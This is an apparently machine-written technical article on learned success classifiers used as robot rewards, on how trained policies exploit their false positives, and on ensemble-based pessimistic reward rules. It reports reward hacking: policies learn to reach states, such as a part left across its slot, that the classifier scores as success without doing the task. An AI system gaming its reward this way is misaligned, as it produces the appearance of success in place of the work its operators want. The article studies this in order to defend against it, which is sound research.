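# Ensembles and pessimistic rewards from learned success classifiers in robot learning

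## Success classifiers as rewards, and how robot policies exploit them

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm changes its behaviour to increase future reward. For many manipulation tasks, the reward comes from a neural network that estimates from camera images whether the robot has completed the task. Robots trained this way sometimes learn behaviour that the network mistakes for success. One defence is to train several networks and give the robot a lower reward when their estimates differ.

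When a robot arm presses a memory module into its slot on a circuit board, a person can usually see at a glance whether the module is in. Writing a program to judge this from pixels is much harder, because the program must first find the module, the slot and the gripper in the image. Engineers often add sensors instead. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras for tracking fluids, motion capture for tracking objects and accelerometers for measuring how far a door has opened. Every new task then needs its own hardware, and a rope or a cloth would need sensors along its whole length. A person cannot score every state either, because a training run passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of them. So a person usually labels some of the images, and a network learns to label the rest.

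A state is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, which here is roughly the camera image. The policy is the rule, nearly always another neural network, that picks an action in each state. A rollout is one execution of the policy from start to end, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

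### From labelled images to a reward

A success classifier is a learned model that takes a state $s$ and outputs $p(\text{success} \mid s)$, a number between 0 and 1. Its training set is a list of images $s_n$, each with a label $y_n$: 1 if the image shows the task completed, 0 if it does not. Training adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_n \big[\, y_n \log p(\text{success} \mid s_n) + (1-y_n)\log\big(1-p(\text{success} \mid s_n)\big)\big]$$

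Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. An output of 0.99 on a failure adds about 4.6, while an output of 0.5 adds about 0.7. The loss is summed only over the labelled images.

There are two common ways to turn a classifier's output into a reward. Singh and colleagues use $\log p(\text{success} \mid s)$, which is close to zero when the predicted probability of success is near 1 and strongly negative when it is near 0. This reward often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which gives the policy some information about which direction to move. The other way is to apply a threshold. *PAKT* (2026) describes a system that learns four assembly tasks, including peg insertion and memory module insertion, with a separate classifier for each task that takes images from the robot's wrist cameras as input. The reward is 1 if the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Outputs of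 0.10 and 0.80 both give a reward of 0, so the policy is not rewarded for partial progress.

Success classifiers are one type of reward model, which is any learned model whose output serves as reward. The newest reward models are vision-language models. They are trained on very large collections of images and text, and can evaluate a video against a written instruction without any labelled examples of the task.

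### How exploitation happens

The labelled images show successes and whatever failures somebody collected, which together cover a tiny part of what the camera could see. The loss has no terms for states outside that part, so training doesn't fix the network's output there, and in some of those states the output is close to 1. For example, the module might lie across the slot at an angle that makes it look flush from the wrist camera.

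Policy training can make even a rare mistake of this kind harmful, because it tries variations and reinforces those the classifier scores highly, whether the task is finished or the view is misleading. Inserting a part takes precision, and leaving it across the slot takes very little, so training may well find the false success first. As training reinforces that behavior, an error that appeared in one of a thousand rollouts at the start can appear in all of them by the end.

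A policy exploits the classifier when it raises the learned reward by reaching states that the model misjudges, without doing the task. Singh and colleagues argue that preventing this with a fixed classifier requires failure examples that cover the entire state space, which is impossible for images. Their own remedy, which asks a user about high-scoring states, is one of several methods that add labels during training.

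Ordinary testing on labelled images kept out of training can miss this problem, because those images come from the same collection as the training images. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is accurate on off-distribution states, the ones unlike the training data, and the policy is moving toward those states. Even if the policy never exploited the classifier, most of the rewards could be wrong when successes are rare. Suppose a classifier recognises 97% of successes and wrongly accepts 1% of failures. On a test set that is half successes, 99% of the images it accepts are real successes. Early in training, when perhaps one state in a thousand is a success, only about 9% of the states it rewards are real successes, even though its error rates are the same.

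*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that vision-language reward models can do well in testing but poorly in training agents for games and simulated navigation. The reward models were fine-tuned on expert play, and in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, about 98% of their rewards on the validation set were correct. Agents that learned from these rewards scored 9.4 and 10.8 in the game, against 16.8 for an agent that received no such reward. Part of this shortfall arose because the rewards followed a fixed list of instructions in a game that calls for improvisation, but the high validation accuracy gave no indication that the agents would do so poorly.

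A reward model that does well on average can also do badly on one category of failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a robot reward model called Robometer scores a success above a failure, where 0.5 is chance. The figure was 0.850 against all failures of the initial policy, but 0.539 against failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. *Robometer* (2026) reports the same kind of error in a rival model. Most failures are easy to spot because the robot has barely done anything, and these easy cases dominate the average. Training does little to keep the policy's failures among them. Luo and colleagues cite a related, more general result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that a reward model with a low prediction error can still lead to a policy that does badly on the true reward.

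### The Assemble-Nut experiment

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) shows the whole sequence in an experiment on Assemble-Nut, a task from the MetaWorld simulator in which a robot arm must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. A vision-language model supplied the policy's only reward. At every time step, it received a few frames of the rollout with the task description and returned 1 for completed or 0 for not completed. The simulator also tracked whether the task was actually complete, but the policy did not receive this information.

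The learning method first trains a policy to imitate expert demonstrations, then trains a second policy by reinforcement learning. At each step it takes whichever of the two proposed actions has the higher estimated value. This gave the robot a sensible starting point and should have made learning easier. Over five training runs with different random seeds, however, the predicted reward rose but the robot never reached true success. In an example sequence, the model began giving reward before the nut was on the peg.

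Gumbsch and colleagues also tested the same model on the demonstrations, which they cut into clips ending at successive time steps. The model rewarded 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished but only 0.6% of those in which it was finished, so an unfinished clip was about nine times as likely to earn a reward. A policy trained on this signal had more to gain from stopping short than from finishing the task. The experiment is therefore a clear case of exploitation, but it is poor evidence of how much harm false positives do by themselves, because the model also missed nearly all the successes.

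### Why the defence leans downwards

A success classifier can score a failure as a success (a false positive) or a success as a failure (a false negative). Pessimistic rewards reduce false positives but allow more false negatives. The argument for this trade is that a policy learns to reach high-scoring states, so it will return repeatedly to a false positive. A false negative only removes the incentive to return to one success, and the policy may find another that scores high.

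Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested the asymmetry early on by deliberately corrupting the reward for a simple task, in which a robot arm had to bring its hand within a small distance of a target point. One version of the reward turned each negative reward positive with a fixed probability, the false positive rate, and the other turned each positive reward negative with a fixed probability, the false negative rate. They trained the same algorithm on both versions at increasing rates. The arm still learned the task at a very large false negative rate, but its performance dropped sharply as the false positive rate rose.

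This experiment measures the effect of noise more than exploitation. If the flips are drawn afresh at every step, every failed state is equally likely to be rewarded, so the policy has no particular states to seek out. False positives and false negatives at the same rate $q$ also have the same average effect. Either one shrinks the gap between the average rewards for success and failure to $(1-q)$ times its true size, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The difference in results likely comes from how common failures are. If one step in fifty is a success, a false positive rate of 10% produces about five false rewards for every true one, and the learner has to find the true one among them. A false negative rate of 10% removes only a tenth of the few true rewards. The result therefore supports erring towards low rewards, though more because of noise than because the policy seeks out mistakes.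 A learned classifier makes its mistakes in the same places every time, which should be worse because the policy can learn to reach them.

Huang and colleagues put the false rewards in fixed places. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to cross several rooms and leave by a door. An agent with only an exploration bonus, a small reward for novelty, succeeded every time. An agent that also received accurate rewards for intermediate steps did too, and it learned slightly faster. When the researchers gave a small reward anywhere within a certain radius of each intermediate target, the success rate fell to 73.3%. These agents more often reached dead ends such as falling off cliffs, because a fall could pass close enough to a target to earn the reward. When the researchers rewarded the steps in any order, the success rate fell to 16.7%, because agents kept heading for the door,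 the last step, without the key that opens it. In a separate test, removing rewards from a share of the map harmed performance less than adding small false ones to it.

They also offer a theoretical argument. It treats the vision-language reward as a heuristic $h(s)$, a guess at how much reward the agent can still collect from state $s$, and builds on earlier work by Cheng and colleagues (2021) that splits the shortfall of a policy into two parts. One part is ordinary incomplete learning. The other, the bias, comes from the heuristic, and it obeys

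$$\text{Bias} \le (1-\beta)\gamma\,(B_1 + B_2)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\beta$ sets how much the heuristic counts. $B_1$ adds up how far the heuristic falls below the true value along the rollouts of the *best* policy. $B_2$ adds up how far it rises above the achievable value along the rollouts of the policy *in training*. If the heuristic is pessimistic, meaning that it never promises more at a state than the best next step can deliver, $B_2$ is zero or less and only $B_1$ remains. A single overestimate can break that condition, even if the heuristic is cautious about every state that follows. And $B_2$ depends on where the learner goes. A learner drawn to overestimated states visits more of them, $B_2$ grows, and no simple bound on it is available.

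The argument captures exploitation rather well, but it doesn't prove that false negatives are harmless. Lowering the heuristic still makes $B_1$ larger, and the argument compares only upper limits on the damage, so the actual damage can be anywhere below them. In this framework, the vision-language reward also supplements a true reward from the game, so an agent can still learn from the game if the vision-language reward fails entirely. A robot that gets its whole reward from a success classifier has no other reward to learn from.

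This strategy works only if some successes are still rewarded. Lin and colleagues note that an agent can go without reward for one successful observation if it gets reward for another, though it may learn more slowly and settle on a worse policy. They propose a cautious reward that is positive only when the observation matches the goal image exactly, so it has no false positives. If any two acceptable outcomes lie at most $d$ steps apart, a policy that is optimal for this reward reaches an acceptable outcome at most $d$ steps later than the best possible policy would. But in a continuous world no two images ever match exactly, so the robot would never receive the reward. They solve this by relabelling each rollout afterwards, treating the image the robot happened to reach as the goal and rewarding the robot for reaching it. This works for a robot that must learn to reach many goals, but is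 not much use for one that must learn a single task, such as seating a memory module.

The instructions that Gumbsch and colleagues gave their vision-language model show that a reward needs few false positives but must still recognise some successes. They had a second model rewrite the task instruction automatically, and scored each version on the demonstration clips with a hundred times more weight on avoiding false positives than on recognising successes. On PickPlace-Can, in which an arm moves a can into its container, the model with the original wording rewarded every finished clip and 26.1% of the unfinished ones. The new wording cut the false positives to zero and the recognised successes to 68.8%, and policies trained with it did better. On Stick-Pull, in which an arm must grasp a stick and pull a box with it, the model with the original wording answered 0 to every clip. A policy can't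 exploit a reward like that, but it can't learn from it either. Once the automatic search had found an instruction that never produced a reward, it rarely moved away from it, and the experimenters had to restart the search several times from different points.

### Two reasons for a doubtful score

If caution has drawbacks, it makes sense to be cautious only where the classifier is likely to be wrong, but the classifier's own output is a poor guide to where that is. For example, it could output 0.6 for an image of the memory module for two quite different reasons.

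The image may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. For example, the gripper may have come in from an unusual side, and no labelled example shows the slot from there. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and a few dozen labels of similar images would remove it. Or the image may be familiar, but the gripper covers the one edge that shows whether the module has clicked in. If the module is in place in 60% of such cases, 0.6 is the correct output, and more labels would not change that. A second camera or a force sensor would help.

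Policies mainly exploit the first kind, because the classifier has too little data there to constrain its output. It may well score an unfamiliar image 0.99 instead of 0.6, and the error can't be detected from that score alone. The second kind is less harmful as long as 60% of the views with a hidden edge are successes. That rate may fall, since a policy that earns a decent reward whenever the edge is hidden could learn to hide it, which would make success less common among those views.

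Pessimistic aggregation addresses the first kind by training an ensemble of success classifiers to make the same judgement and treating their disagreement about an image as a sign that the training data lack similar images. It then combines their predictions so that disagreement lowers the reward. The simplest version uses the lowest score from any classifier as the reward.

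## How ensembles and Bayesian classifiers measure uncertainty

Networks trained on the same labelled images can score a new image differently. A success classifier may have millions of weights and only a few thousand labelled images, so many settings of the weights fit the labels about equally well. The setting that training reaches depends on chance, because the weights start at random values and the training algorithm works through the images in small, randomly ordered batches. According to *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), different starting weights generally lead to a different network, and the order of the data also affects the result.

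The networks still give similar scores near the labelled images, since they all have to fit the same labels, but their scores can differ elsewhere. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried et al., 2020) describes one way this happens. Many units inside a network output zero on all the training data. The weight that carries such a unit's output to the final score then has no effect on how well the network fits the labels, so fitting the labels doesn't change it. If an unusual image switches the unit on, that weight affects the score, and its value differs from one network to the next.

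### Measuring disagreement

Suppose an ensemble has $K$ members, and member $k$ gives state $s$ the success probability $p_k(s)$. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are

$$\bar p(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(s), \qquad \sigma(s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k(s)-\bar p(s)\big)^2}$$

The standard deviation is the simplest measure of disagreement. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an astronomy paper, uses it.

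The other common measure starts from entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The entropy of the mean score splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k) + I$$

The first part is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. The second, $I$, is the mutual information between the predicted outcome and the choice of member, or how much the prediction depends on which member makes it. It is zero when all members give the same score and grows as their scores diverge. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which grows with the spread of the members' predictions, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is ambiguity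 in the labels themselves and pushes the predictions towards the middle.

Two images can have the same mean score even if the ensemble's members agree on one and disagree on the other. For example, five members all give the first image 0.5. On the second, two members output 0.05, two output 0.95 and one outputs 0.5.

| Scores of the five members | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy of the mean | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
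|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 bit | 0.43 bits | 0.57 bits |

A reward based on the mean is the same for both images. Only the second image shows epistemic uncertainty, because four members make confident predictions that contradict each other, and labels for similar images would probably resolve the disagreement. The first image could be the view in which the gripper hides the edge of the memory module, where more labels would not help. Both the standard deviation and the mutual information are higher for the second image. The standard deviation is easier to subtract from a reward because it is in the same units as the score.

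### Separate networks

The most direct way to build members is to train the whole network several times, which produces a deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trained every member on the full dataset, with its own random starting weights and random order of examples, and found that this randomness was enough for the ensemble to work well. Five members require five training runs, memory for five sets of weights, and five passes for every image that needs a score. The added computing time may be small compared with the robot's own time if the success classifier is small, but usually not if it is a vision-language model with billions of weights.

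An older technique, bootstrap resampling, also varies the data. Each member gets a training set of the original size, drawn with replacement from the original images, so the set contains about 63% of them, some more than once. This takes no more compute than a deep ensemble, but the results with neural networks are poor. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse, and *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) found no improvement. According to *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024), the ensemble can even be worse than one network trained on all the data. Networks generally do better with more data, and success images are often scarce. With only 50, each member's training set leaves out about 18.

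Deep ensembles have a weakness of their own, which comes from a routine precaution. To prevent overfitting, engineers often add a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. In an ensemble, this pulls the weights that the labels leave free towards the *same* value in every member, and much of the disagreement on unfamiliar images goes with it. Pearce and colleagues pull each member towards a different point instead. They draw a random set of anchor weights $\theta^{\text{anc}}_k$ for each member before training and then minimise

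$$\mathcal{L}_k = \frac{1}{N}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta_k) + \sum_i \frac{(\theta_{k,i}-\theta^{\text{anc}}_{k,i})^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$ is the cross-entropy loss of member $k$ on the $N$ labelled images and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance from which they drew the anchors for weight $i$. Weights that the labels determine move to fit them. The others stay near their anchors, which differ between members. The cost is that of a deep ensemble, and 5 to 10 networks were enough in their experiments.

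The anchors are meant to approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights that are plausible before training, and uses the labels to update it to a posterior. Pearce and colleagues draw the anchors from the prior and show, in a simplified case where all distributions are normal, that the trained members are centred correctly on the posterior but usually spread too little. In one of their numerical examples, the variance of a weight is 0.49, while the true posterior variance is 0.95. The spread is exactly right for weights that don't affect the fit to the training data. This is encouraging because those weights are a main source of disagreement on unfamiliar images.

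In a test on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, five-member ensembles classified images from categories absent from training. The measure was how often an ensemble gave one class a probability of at least 90%. On random noise, an ensemble pulled towards zero did so 14.3% of the time, one with no penalty 4.5% and the anchored one 0.6%. On "edge" images, which resemble the training data far more closely, the anchored ensemble did so 45.2% of the time, slightly more often than the one pulled towards zero. Five members can average 90% only if each gives at least 50%, so on nearly half of the edge images, every member gave the same wrong class a probability of at least 50%. A memory module lying across its slot is much more like an edge image than like random noise.

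Pearce and colleagues also tried anchored ensembles on FetchPush, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a cube to a goal. Five networks estimated the return of each action, and the spread of their estimates served as the agent's uncertainty. After 40,000 training episodes, the estimates were close together when the cube and goal were in familiar positions or the cube had already reached the goal. They varied widely for every action when the goal was in a position the agent had never encountered. This is the desired pattern, but the evidence is a single figure with three chosen situations. The networks also predicted returns rather than judging success, and they learned from the simulator's true reward.

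### Members from one network

Training several networks takes a lot of compute, so some methods create all the ensemble members from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step, and engineers normally turn it off after training. Dropout sampling leaves it on, passes the same image through the network several times, and treats each pass as a member. This takes one training run and no extra memory, though every member still needs its own pass. The members differ only in which units are off.

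Monte Carlo dropout, which makes each prediction with a random selection of the network's units, tends to understate uncertainty. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) argues that this happens because the selections overlap heavily, which makes their predictions strongly correlated. Training increases the correlation because every unit has to work alongside every other, so different selections converge on similar answers. The members of a deep ensemble are trained separately, so they don't face this pressure to agree.

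Masksembles, their alternative, replaces the endless supply of random selections with a few fixed ones, called masks. Each mask keeps $m$ units out of a layer of $mS$, where the designer sets the scale $S$. Two random masks share $m/S$ units on average and together cover $2m-m/S$, so the overlap between them, the shared units as a fraction of the covered ones, is roughly

$$\frac{m/S}{2m-m/S} = \frac{1}{2S-1}$$

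In Masksembles, the scale $S$ controls how much the masks overlap. The masks are identical at $S=1$, and their overlap falls to 0.38 at $S=1.8$ and 0.2 at $S=3$. During training, each image goes through one mask picked at random. To score a new image, the network applies all the masks and compares the results. With a very large scale, the masks share almost nothing and behave like separate networks, while a very large number of masks reproduces dropout sampling. Durasov and colleagues report results on par with deep ensembles on two standard image-recognition datasets, with much less training time and memory. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) tested four masks and four dropout samples in the same reinforcement learning agent. Training speed was comparable, but Masksembles gave faster predictions because one pass produced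 all four.

Another shortcut, for classifiers built on a large pretrained vision network, is to freeze that network (the backbone) and train several small output networks (heads) on its features. Each image needs only one pass through the backbone, and the heads take so little compute that even fifty of them are practical. But the heads differ only in how they use the same features, and sometimes they don't differ at all. If a head is a single layer trained with cross-entropy and a weight penalty, its loss has exactly one minimum, so every random start leads to the same weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend bootstrap resampling for models of this kind. Camera frames from one rollout look nearly alike, so resampling whole rollouts probably makes more sense than resampling single frames.

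A Bayesian last layer takes this further and replaces the heads with a distribution over the weights of one final layer. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of features for state $s$ and $\mathbf{w}$ the final weights, the output before it becomes a probability is $\mathbf{w}^\top\phi(s)$, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\mathbf{w}^\top\phi(s)\big] = \phi(s)^\top\,\Sigma\,\phi(s)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the weights. For a model that predicts a number with normal noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, there is an exact formula:

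$$\Sigma = \Big(\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\sum_n \phi(s_n)\phi(s_n)^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Each training example shrinks the variance along the direction of its own features. Success labels are 0 or 1, and for those no exact formula exists, so engineers often settle for a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights, known as the Laplace approximation. They can then draw weights from it and treat each draw as a member. The only costs beyond a single classifier are one matrix, with a row and a column for every feature, and the draws. (Conditional normalised maximum likelihood, which refits a classifier with the new image labelled each way in turn, is another route to uncertainty from one classifier.)

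Pearce and colleagues work through a small example with two hidden units, one input $x$ and two training points at $x=-5$ and $x=5$. With their posterior, the variance of the prediction rises from about 0.10 at $x=-5$ to about 0.70 at $x=-10$, where there are no data, as intended. But for any $x$ above 0.25, both units output zero and the variance is also zero, whether at the training point $x=5$ or far from the data at $x=500$.

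### Agreement far from the data

A frozen backbone can do the same thing with images. If it gives the heads almost identical features for a seated module and one that sits a millimetre too high, every head will score both highly. Training each member's full network from its own random start reduces this risk, but it can't recover detail that the camera doesn't resolve.

Ensemble members can also appear to agree because of how their outputs are converted to probabilities. A classifier usually does this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out near 0 and 1. If five members give an unfamiliar image raw outputs of 6, 9, 14, 20 and 30, the standard deviation is 8.5. After the sigmoid, all five probabilities are above 0.997, and their standard deviation is about 0.001. Raw outputs this large are common far from the data, because in many networks the output keeps growing as the input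 moves further in the same direction. Comparing the members' outputs before the sigmoid reveals the spread, but all five members still classify the image as a success.

Different starting weights also don't guarantee that ensemble members learn different cues. In most demonstrations of an insertion task, the gripper releases the part and withdraws at the end. A withdrawn gripper is therefore a good sign of success in the training data, and it is easier to detect than a gap of a few pixels at the slot. All five members may well learn to rely on it. A policy that drops the part on the table and withdraws would then get five high scores, with no disagreement to penalise. Members that start from the same pretrained network are probably more prone to such shared errors.

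### Calibration where it matters

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that nine in ten of the images it scores at 0.9 are successes. Engineers usually check this on held-out labelled images, where they can also test whether ensemble members are wrong more often when they disagree. A classifier that passes these checks can still be a poor reward, because during training the policy starts to produce images unlike the held-out ones. If all five members wrongly accept one kind of failure that is easier to produce than a success, their high scores could be right 99% of the time on held-out images and still reward mostly failures later in training.

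Calibration on the states that the policy is trained to reach therefore has to be measured separately, and it changes as the policy changes. The only direct way to measure it is to label high-scoring states from recent rollouts and compare the labels with the classifier's scores.

A result from Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, points the same way, although it concerns the rewards themselves rather than the uncertainty. They trained reward models from six kinds of simulated human feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, mostly for simulated walking robots. The match between a model's rewards and the true reward on validation data was a poor predictor of how well agents trained on that model performed. In Ant, a four-legged robot, the rewards matched closely but the agents did badly, while in Humanoid the match was weaker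 and some agents came close to expert level. They caution that their reward models are well defined only for behaviour like that in the training data.

### Two uses in reward learning

Metz and colleagues built these reward models with Masksembles. They placed a mask layer after each fully connected layer, used four masks with a scale of 1.8, and took the average of the four predictions as the reward. Averaging reduces errors that differ between members, but it doesn't penalize disagreement, so the two images with a mean of 0.5 would still earn the same reward.

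They chose ensembles partly because of a preliminary experiment, which had mixed results. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, agents trained on comparisons or descriptions performed as well with ensembles as an agent trained on the true reward. Agents trained on ratings, demonstrations or corrections did worse with ensembles than with a single network. Each curve summarised four runs. The experiment did not test pessimism, because the ensemble was used only to supply an average.

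They also used disagreement to combine all six feedback types into one reward, giving each type more weight where its own ensemble members agreed. On HalfCheetah the combination matched the best single type, but on Walker2d, another simulated walker, it did no better than the average of the single types. They suggest that poorly calibrated uncertainty may be part of the reason. This method is also limited as a way to prevent exploitation, because only the relative weights matter in an ordinary weighted average. If all six models are equally unsure about a state, the weights are equal and the reward is no lower than if all six were certain.

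A vision-language model can also form an ensemble whose members are different prompts about the same video. This needs no training, and each member requires one more pass through the model. The members share every weight and differ only in wording. Gumbsch and colleagues showed with rewritten instructions that wording can matter a good deal, but a spread caused by wording is not a clear sign of missing data.

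*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a single prompt for its basic reward. It shows a vision-language model a video with the statement that the robot completes the task, and takes the log-probability of the answer "True" as the reward. To sort whole videos into successes and failures, it adds a second prompt and combines two scores. The first score compares "True" with "False" at several points in the video and measures how far the balance shifts from the first three points to the last three. The second compares "Yes" with "No" as answers to whether the robot completed the instruction. The method standardises each score over all the videos under evaluation, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and adds the two with equal weight.

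With two sizes of the Qwen3-VL model, the sum ranked a success above a failure 93.9% and 96.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. An earlier version of the paper used only the log-probability of "True" near the end of the video and reached 65.4% with the smaller model. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the second prompt, because the first score also changed and Chen and colleagues report no results for either score alone. They also found that formatting the basic prompt as a chat conversation lowered the average rank correlation between the smaller model's scores and the order of the video frames from 0.945 to 0.500 for the same videos and question.

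The combined score would need some changes before it could serve as a reward during training. Scores can't be standardised over a finished set of videos while the robot is still producing them, although a running mean and standard deviation could be used instead, as Metz and colleagues did when they first tried averaging feedback types. Adding the scores also lets a high one offset a low one, so a video with standardised scores of 2 and −1 gets the same total as a video with 0.5 on both.

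## Rules for turning several predictions into one cautious reward

An ensemble of classifiers gives each image several scores, but the learning algorithm needs a single reward. The rule for combining the scores determines the reward the robot gets when the classifiers disagree about an image.

Suppose five ensemble members score two images of the memory module. The first image shows a success, with the module seated and a view similar to the training images. The scores are 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.98. The second shows the module lying across the slot, a failure that appears in no labelled image. The scores are 0.99, 0.95, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.90.

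| Rule | Formula | Familiar success | Novel failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar p=\frac1K\sum_k p_k$ | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Minimum | $\min_k p_k$ | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Low quantile (25%) | second-lowest of the five scores | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Lower confidence bound, $c=1$ | $\bar p-c\,\sigma$ | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Product | $\prod_k p_k$ | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Unanimous vote at 0.5 | 1 if every $p_k>0.5$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
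| Soft minimum, $\lambda=5$ | $-\frac1\lambda\log\big(\frac1K\sum_k e^{-\lambda p_k}\big)$ | 0.98 | 0.35 |

If the robot earns 1 when the combined score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, it earns 1 for the novel failure under the mean and 0 under every other rule in the table. It earns 1 for the familiar success under all of them. But a true success seen from a new camera angle could get the same five scores as the novel failure, and the robot would then earn 0 for it under every cautious rule, because the rules use only those scores.

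The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of rule. At the threshold of 0.85 used in *PAKT*, even the mean gives no reward for the novel failure, although three of the five members would reward it if used alone.

### Mean, minimum, quantile and confidence bound

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare several of these rules for language models, where a reward model scores written answers. They point out that the mean is not conservative, because one member that overestimates the reward still raises the average. With five members and no threshold, a policy that fools one member completely can raise the mean by up to 0.2.

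Taking the minimum of the members' predictions prevents this. As long as one member doesn't overestimate the true reward, the combined reward doesn't either, and there is no coefficient to tune. The drawback is that one mistaken low score is enough to make the reward for a success low. If a member has learned to give low scores whenever a cable is in view, the combined reward will be low in those states, whatever the other four members predict. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also tried the minimum on language models in *Helping or Herding?* and found it worse than the mean, the median and a confidence bound.

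Using a low quantile of the scores instead of the minimum keeps one faulty member from blocking the reward for a success. With five members, the 25% quantile is the second-lowest score, so a failure gets a high reward only if at least four members wrongly score it high. The quantile has to be low. The median of the novel failure's scores, for example, is 0.90, which is an even higher reward than the mean would give.

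The lower confidence bound, $\bar p-c\,\sigma$, uses all the scores and lets the designer set the amount of caution with $c$. For the novel failure, $\sigma$ is 0.37, and any $c$ above 0.4 brings the bound below 0.5. The familiar success hardly changes because its $\sigma$ is only 0.01. Some implementations divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$ when computing $\sigma$, which raises 0.37 to 0.42 and, at $c=1$, lowers the bound from 0.28 to 0.23. The effect of a given $c$ therefore depends on which formula is used for $\sigma$.

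Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.5 did best in one of their tests, but on the novel failure it lowers the reward only from 0.65 to 0.58. Their rewards weren't probabilities, and the best coefficient depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred. A coefficient that works well for one kind of reward model is therefore a poor guide for another.

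Unlike the other rules in the table, the confidence bound can also fall when a score rises. If all five members give an image 0.5, the bound at $c=1$ is 0.5. If one of them changes to 1.0, the mean rises to 0.6 but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.2, so the bound drops to 0.4. This is consistent with penalising disagreement, but it means the robot can lose reward because one member scores a success correctly before the others.

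### Products and votes

If condition $k$ holds with probability $p_k$ and the conditions are independent, the probability that all of them hold is the product of the $p_k$. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this product to train language models to be both helpful and harmless. Their reward is the sum of the log probabilities, which equals the log of the product.

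In one of the paper's examples, the first answer has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two properties, and the second has 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Adding the models' raw outputs, as engineers commonly do, gives both answers the same total. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.81 and 0.45, which favours the more balanced first answer. The argument holds only if the judgements of the two properties are independent for a given answer.

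That assumption may suit a robot with one classifier for whether the module is in the slot and another for whether the gripper has let go. But the members of an ensemble all predict the same condition. If five members each give an image 0.9, they agree completely, yet the product is only 0.59. The product therefore lowers the reward when the image is ambiguous as well as when the members disagree.

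Taking the $K$th root turns the product into the geometric mean, which returns 0.9 when every member gives 0.9. The novel failure gets 0.48, barely below the threshold. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) notes that taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging log-probabilities. If the reward is the logarithm of the combined score, switching from the geometric mean to the product multiplies the reward by $K$, which leaves the best policy unchanged unless the reward has another term, such as a penalty per step.

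When all members use the same threshold, requiring a unanimous vote is equivalent to applying that threshold to the lowest score, since all five scores exceed 0.5 exactly when the lowest one does. Requiring at least four votes out of five is equivalent to applying the threshold to the second-lowest score. Voting differs from these rules only if members have different thresholds, which would help if some members tend to score higher than others.

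### The soft minimum as a worst case

The mean gives every member equal weight, while the minimum gives all the weight to one. The soft minimum covers the range between them:

$$\tilde r=-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda r}\big]$$

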